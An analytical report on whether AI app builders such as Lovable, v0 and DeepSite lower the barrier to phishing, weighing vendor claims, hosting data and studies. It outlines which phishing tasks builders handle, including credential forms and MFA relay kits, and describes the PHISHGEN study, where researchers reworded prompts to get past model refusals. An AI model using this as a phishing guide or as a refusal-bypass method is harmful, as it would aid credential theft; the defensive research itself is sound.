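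IRONSCALES argues that blocking lovable.app completely would also break real business tools, which is why most reputation services leave the domain alone. Blocking has probably become more disruptive since Proofpoint gave its advice, because Lovable has grown and is now pursuing large customers, as The Next Web's *Lovable makes Google Cloud a primary partner to win over corporate buyers* reports. It could affect even an organisation that has never used Lovable, since a supplier's order form may run on it.

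Much of the harm from blocking also falls on people who have no say in the decision. A small business with a free Lovable site may never learn that some offices can't open its booking page. It can avoid the block by moving to its own domain, but only on a paid plan. Widespread blocking would make the free service less useful to the honest people it was designed for, while criminals could move to another host, such as Vercel. IRONSCALES expects criminals to keep changing platforms as each one improves its defences. An allow-list that covered only Lovable would soon be out of date, but extending it to every similar host would block far more legitimate sites.

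The advice is sound for a bank's payments team, which uses a short and stable list of outside services. It suits a university much less well, because students and staff open unfamiliar sites all day and many of them may be building their own. Organisations in between could apply the rule only to links in email from unknown senders, which carry most of the danger. Trend Micro recommends less drastic measures, including filters that follow redirects and password managers, which do not fill in a password on a false site. Staff can still type the password by hand, but having to do so may make them suspicious.

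## Whether AI builders make phishing easier

### Proofpoint's claim and its later statements

In August 2025, Proofpoint saw little impact from AI-written emails and scripts, but argued that some AI tools, including website builders, could "significantly lower the barrier to entry" for cybercriminals. In its key findings, it wrote that the barrier "has never been lower". Proofpoint published no measure of the barrier, so this comparison was its researchers' judgement.

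Proofpoint acknowledged that criminals could always copy the HTML and CSS of a real site, the code for its content and appearance. It thought the slow part was making something new, either to impersonate a brand or to pose as a legitimate business. By that reasoning, a builder adds little to a fake Microsoft login page, because criminals can copy the real one. But a copied page lacks the code that receives what victims type, because that code runs on the real company's server and never reaches a visitor's browser. A phisher had to write this code or get it from a kit.

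Proofpoint also expected AI builders to give criminals more time for the rest of an attack. This would help people who already phish, whereas a lower barrier to entry would enable people who couldn't phish before. Proofpoint did not identify any newcomers behind the Lovable campaigns it reported.

Proofpoint has not withdrawn its claim about AI builders, but its researcher Selena Larson now stresses that the results are often poor. *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports that she told a Dublin conference on 11 November 2026 that AI had made criminals faster without making their attacks more sophisticated. Her example was TA4903, a group specialising in business email fraud that now makes most of its phishing sites with AI coding tools. The sites are simple and resemble one another, which makes them easier for targets to spot. Builders could still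 have made phishing easier if sites are worse because less skilled people may now be making them. But TA4903 is an established group, so the decline in its sites shows experienced criminals taking a shortcut.

Three weeks before Larson's talk, Proofpoint argued that fluent, varied messages weaken filters that look for unusual behaviour. It was promoting a filter that judges a message's purpose instead. The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) describes one example, a criminal who wrote to more than 30 estate agents at one company, each time from a different account and about a different property. Larson, by contrast, thought polished writing could make a message less believable. Both claims may be right, since a message can get past a filter and still seem odd to its reader. But Proofpoint's October argument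 is hard to reconcile with "little impact", unless the impact has grown since 2025.

### Which tasks a builder takes over

The table shows which parts of a phishing operation an AI app builder can handle and which still require skill, money or a rented kit.

| Task | What an AI app builder supplies | What the criminal still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Page design | Nearly all of it, from a description or screenshot | Enough care to notice mistakes |
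| Collecting what victims type | A form and the code that sends the data on | Somewhere to receive it, such as a Telegram channel |
| Hosting | Free hosting, available at once | New accounts after takedowns |
| Reputable domain | An address under the builder's own domain | Money for a separate domain, if the name has to look right |
| Delivery | At most, the wording of the message | Recipients' addresses and a sender that filters accept |
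| MFA relay | A form that asks for a code | A rented kit, or the skill to run a relay |
| Use of the stolen data | Nothing | Time and a way to turn the data into money |

Getting people to visit a phishing page can take longer than building it. Malwarebytes' *Criminals are using AI website builders to clone major brands* (2026) describes a fake version of the antivirus company's site. Its operator registered the domain in 2019 and started adding Malwarebytes branding in 2022, years before using AI-assisted tools to make a full copy. The operator also spread links through comment spam and set up PayPal payments that hid the merchant's name.

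Getting past MFA is the largest gap in what AI builders provide. A page made with a builder can ask for a code, as the fake UPS site did, but someone then has to use the code before it expires. Criminals usually rent the tools for taking over MFA-protected accounts automatically. SC Media's *EvilTokens phishing service scales attacks 1,380% with AI integration* (2026) gives subscription prices of $600 to $1,500 for EvilTokens, which used device-code phishing. According to Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026), the security company Huntress measured a 1,380% rise in device-code phishing as a whole, comparing the first four months of 2026 with the second half of 2025, so the SC Media headline is wrong to attribute the increase to EvilTokens. Huntress linked much of the rise to rented services that include AI tools, so AI may well have contributed to it, but as part of a paid kit.

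Netcraft, an anti-phishing company, argues in *How the Rise of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Introduced a New Phishing Shortcut* that a free builder is a better deal than a rented phishing kit. A kit subscription costs money and leaves a payment trail that police can follow, while a builder may require only an email address. The argument is convincing for scams that need only a card number or a password. A criminal targeting a company account protected by MFA would still have to rent or build the tools to get past it.

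Other AI tools can help criminals after the theft. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) lists sorting stolen data as one use, and adds that a human is typically still involved in running the attack.

### Free website builders before generative AI

Phishers were already using free website builders on a large scale before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Saha Roy, Karanjit and Nilizadeh (2022), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains*, collected 4.5 million links posted on Twitter and Facebook between January 2020 and August 2022, all leading to sites under another service's domain. They labelled a link as phishing if at least two of the roughly 80 security tools that VirusTotal combines flagged it. This gave them 34,700 phishing links, 25,200 of them on 17 free builders such as Weebly, Wix and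 Google Sites. Two computer security students examined a random 5,000 of the 25,200 by hand and confirmed that 4,656 were phishing.

These builders already offered phishers most of the advantages that security companies later described in Lovable. Hosting was free, so a phisher whose page was blocked could move to another builder at no cost. People with no coding experience could build a phishing page by drag and drop and publish it within minutes, and the builder handled whatever victims typed into the form. Each site inherited the builder's security certificate and, on 14 of the 17 services, a .com address. It also inherited the age of the builder's domain, which had a median of 13.7 years for the confirmed phishing pages, compared with 71 days for the same number of pages on other domains.

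In a revised version of the paper, the researchers added results from FreePhish, a system they built to find new phishing links as people posted them. It found more than 31,400 between November 2022 and March 2023. Blocklists and browser protection caught these pages less often and more slowly than phishing pages on criminals' own domains. The researchers searched only two social networks, so their totals can't be compared with Proofpoint's email figures.

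The older builders could not produce a page from a description. Someone copying a login page had to assemble it piece by piece, and would probably have needed custom code for a form as specialised as the one on the fake UPS site. Moving from an older builder to an AI builder is a smaller change than moving from hand-written code, which most companies use as the comparison.

Lovable was a worse choice than Weebly in one respect. It had launched only a few months before the February 2025 campaign, so its domain had far less than 13 years of history. But a domain's history does not seem to be phishers' only concern. Saha Roy and colleagues had already seen them moving to newer hosts between 2020 and 2022, perhaps because those hosts had less practice at removing phishing sites.

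### The same pattern on other platforms

Criminals have used several other AI platforms for phishing, sometimes to build the page and sometimes only to host it. In July 2025, *Okta observes v0 AI tool used to build phishing sites* (De la Hoz, 2025) reported that criminals were using v0, Vercel's AI builder, to copy several companies' login pages. Okta's researchers did the same with v0 themselves. They also found phishing sites on Vercel that impersonated Microsoft 365 and cryptocurrency companies, but did not attribute those to v0. Okta gave no count of either kind of site.

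Hackread's *Hackers Exploit Vercel GenAI to Mass-Produce Convincing Phishing Sites* covers similar findings by the security company Cofense. It suggests that v0 also helps criminals after a takedown, because they can quickly generate a slightly different replacement site.

The best evidence of AI building comes from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that also hosts small web apps called Spaces. In *Hackers used Hugging Face's AI site builder*, Ahmed (2026) reported in November that the security company Aikido had found 42 phishing pages on Hugging Face, impersonating 28 brands. Criminals had made 29 of the pages with DeepSite, Hugging Face's AI website builder. According to *Reputation Radar #22* (2026), some of their prompts asked DeepSite to hide the pages from search engines and automated tools. Prompts are much stronger evidence than a web address because they show what the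 criminals wanted the AI to do. All 42 pages were paused or offline within two weeks of Aikido's report to Hugging Face.

The other 13 pages were on the same host but did not come from DeepSite, though another AI tool may have written them. *Reputation Radar* also covers a far larger case, in which the software security company JFrog found 3,501 malicious Spaces that advertised computer game cheats and led to malware. The newsletter does not mention an AI builder in that case, and attributes the choice of host to Hugging Face's good reputation.

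Hosting also seems to explain much of what Trend Micro found in 2025. More than half of the fake CAPTCHA sites it found were on Vercel or Netlify, which host sites regardless of how people build them. Trend Micro classified the sites by address, so some of the Vercel sites may have been built with v0.

In 2025 data from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, website generators made up 40.4% of the AI services that criminals misused for phishing. This figure doesn't measure how much phishing involves AI. Website generators accounted for only 4.3% of ordinary AI use among the company's customers, so they seem to attract phishers disproportionately. That is unsurprising, because phishing needs a web page and most other AI tools don't publish one.

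Unit 42's researchers used an AI builder to make a plausible site for their own company from a one-sentence description in under a minute, but did not publish it. They called the real phishing pages they found on AI builders "relatively rudimentary" and thought most people might not fall for them. Writing assistants were the second-largest category, with 29.6% of the misused services, but the researchers saw no clear sign that criminals had used the AI in them. The phishing pages on these services told visitors that they had new documents and linked to a fake login page elsewhere.

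Reports from 2026 describe similarly simple pages. In March, Kaspersky (2026) described criminals using Bubble, a no-code app builder, to make intermediate pages on Bubble's trusted domain. In June, Kaspersky reported the same kind of abuse on Tencent EdgeOne Pages, a service for building and hosting web applications with AI. Davison (2026) reports in *Corporate phishing technique uses popular AI web development platform* that Kaspersky had detected more than 8,000 emails in 30 days, in English, Korean and Russian, warning recipients that their email login was about to expire. The linked page had little more than a form for a name, email address and password.

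Kaspersky's Roman Dedenok said such pages used to require at least basic web development skills. The 2022 study contradicts this, since a Weebly user could have made a form like that without those skills. EdgeOne may have saved the criminals a few minutes, but its domain was probably more useful to them.

Netcraft has the best figures on growth. Reports of abuse on one AI builder it tracks rose from fewer than 250 in January 2025 to more than 4,000 that October. On a second platform, attacks using AI tools rose from about 10 a month to more than 1,500 in March 2026. Netcraft named neither platform and did not say how many legitimate sites they hosted, so the abuse may have grown no faster than the platforms did. It also acknowledged that identifying AI-made sites is "not an exact science". One useful sign is text left over from the AI, which sometimes included a warning about phishing.

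Most phishing still uses neither an AI builder nor free hosting. Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* (2026) counts 1,450,117 attacks from May to July 2026, and 914,576 domains that criminals had registered for phishing. If each domain was used in at least one attack, these domains account for at least 63% of the total. *US financial sector hit by 40,000 phishing URLs in H1 2026* (Udinmwen, 2026) cites Netcraft data showing that one in eight phishing links aimed at American financial firms used free hosting.

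### How well language models build phishing pages

The most thorough test of building phishing pages with AI appeared in October 2026. In *PHISHGEN*, Ji, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 14 language models to imitate the login pages of Amazon, Facebook, PayPal and the bank Wells Fargo, and to write code to save the passwords visitors entered. They gave the models descriptions, screenshots, the real page's code or combinations of these, and reworded many of the prompts to get past refusals. They then submitted invented login details through each page to check whether the code saved them.

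The models complied with 96.8% of the 30,192 prompts, and 96.2% of the resulting pages displayed properly. Only 38.7% of the displayed pages worked from start to finish. The most common fault was a form that seemed to accept the login but saved nothing. Sixty-one people compared a selection of the pages with the real ones and gave them an average score of 2.02 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant nearly identical.

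For comparison, the researchers examined 64 phishing kits that criminals had used against the same four brands, and 37 of them (57.8%) worked. Three models did better: GPT-4.1 (89.7%), Llama 4 (79.1%) and Gemini (70.9%). This comparison is slightly unfair to the kits, because the researchers couldn't verify 13 that had only a placeholder where the criminal's address should be. Without those 13, the kits' success rate rises to 72.5%, just above Gemini's. The researchers also used different tests, running the generated pages but checking where the kits would send the data.

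Removing a model's refusals did not make it a good phishing tool. "Uncensored" models, altered to answer almost anything, complied nearly every time but rarely produced working pages in more than 45% of cases. These models were small, so a large uncensored model might do better. GPT-5 refused more often than any other model and usually left out the brand's name. Only about a third of its pages worked, and many of the failed pages redirected the visitor without saving the password. A criminal turned away by the commercial services can therefore find a model that complies more often, but it will probably be less capable.

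These results probably understate what an app builder can do. Ji and colleagues tested models on their own and excluded hosting, domains and takedowns. They also ruled out editing the code by hand, to represent an attacker with little programming experience. But a Lovable user with equally little experience can ask the builder to fix a form that isn't saving anything. The models were also not new, as GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025.

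### AI building or free hosting

The evidence supports two explanations for the Lovable campaigns. Criminals may have chosen Lovable because its AI built pages they couldn't otherwise have made as quickly, or at all. Or they may have chosen it for free hosting at a trusted address, as they had chosen Weebly, and used the AI because it was included.

The AI is a good explanation for the fake UPS site, which had a working form and which anybody could adapt with a prompt. It also explains why criminals on Hugging Face wrote detailed instructions for DeepSite instead of uploading a finished page. Netcraft has noticed phishers increasingly copying human resources software, benefits portals and little-known suppliers. Ready-made kits concentrate on famous brands, so a tool that can imitate any site on request would be especially useful for these other targets.

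Free hosting is a better explanation for the many pages that needed little building, such as Lovable's CAPTCHA gates, the EdgeOne form and the document notices on writing assistants. It also explains the abuse of services that aren't AI builders. In August 2026, Kaspersky counted more than 390,000 phishing attacks over 12 months that used cloud platforms such as Cloudflare Workers, Vercel, Netlify and GitHub Pages. Free hosting alone does not explain why phishers would choose an AI builder over these alternatives, although a new service with weak checks might attract them for a while.

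AI builders have some of the data that could show whether their tools make phishing easier. Lovable can see which removed sites were full imitations and which were bare redirectors, how many prompts each one took, and whether the user wrote the page or copied someone else's. If most were redirectors made with one short prompt, the AI contributed little. Lovable's rule changes could also serve as a test. Its check on prompts made building harder, while its later limit of five subdomains on free accounts restricted hosting. Monthly counts of malicious sites before and after each change would show which had more effect on phishing, if Lovable's other defences stayed the same.

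Determining whether AI builders have increased phishing or just moved it from older hosts requires figures from those hosts too. If phishing on Weebly and similar services fell by as much as it rose on AI builders, criminals probably just changed hosts. *Phishing Landscape 2026* (Strutt and Piscitello, 2026) compares yearly counts of attacks hosted on free or cheap accounts, which is the right kind of data for this question.

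Neither set of figures would directly test Proofpoint's claim about the barrier to entry, because they count pages and attacks rather than people. One experienced criminal with a builder can produce as many pages as a large group of beginners. Testing the claim would require evidence, for example from arrests or seized accounts, of whether more of the people involved were new to phishing and lacked technical skills.
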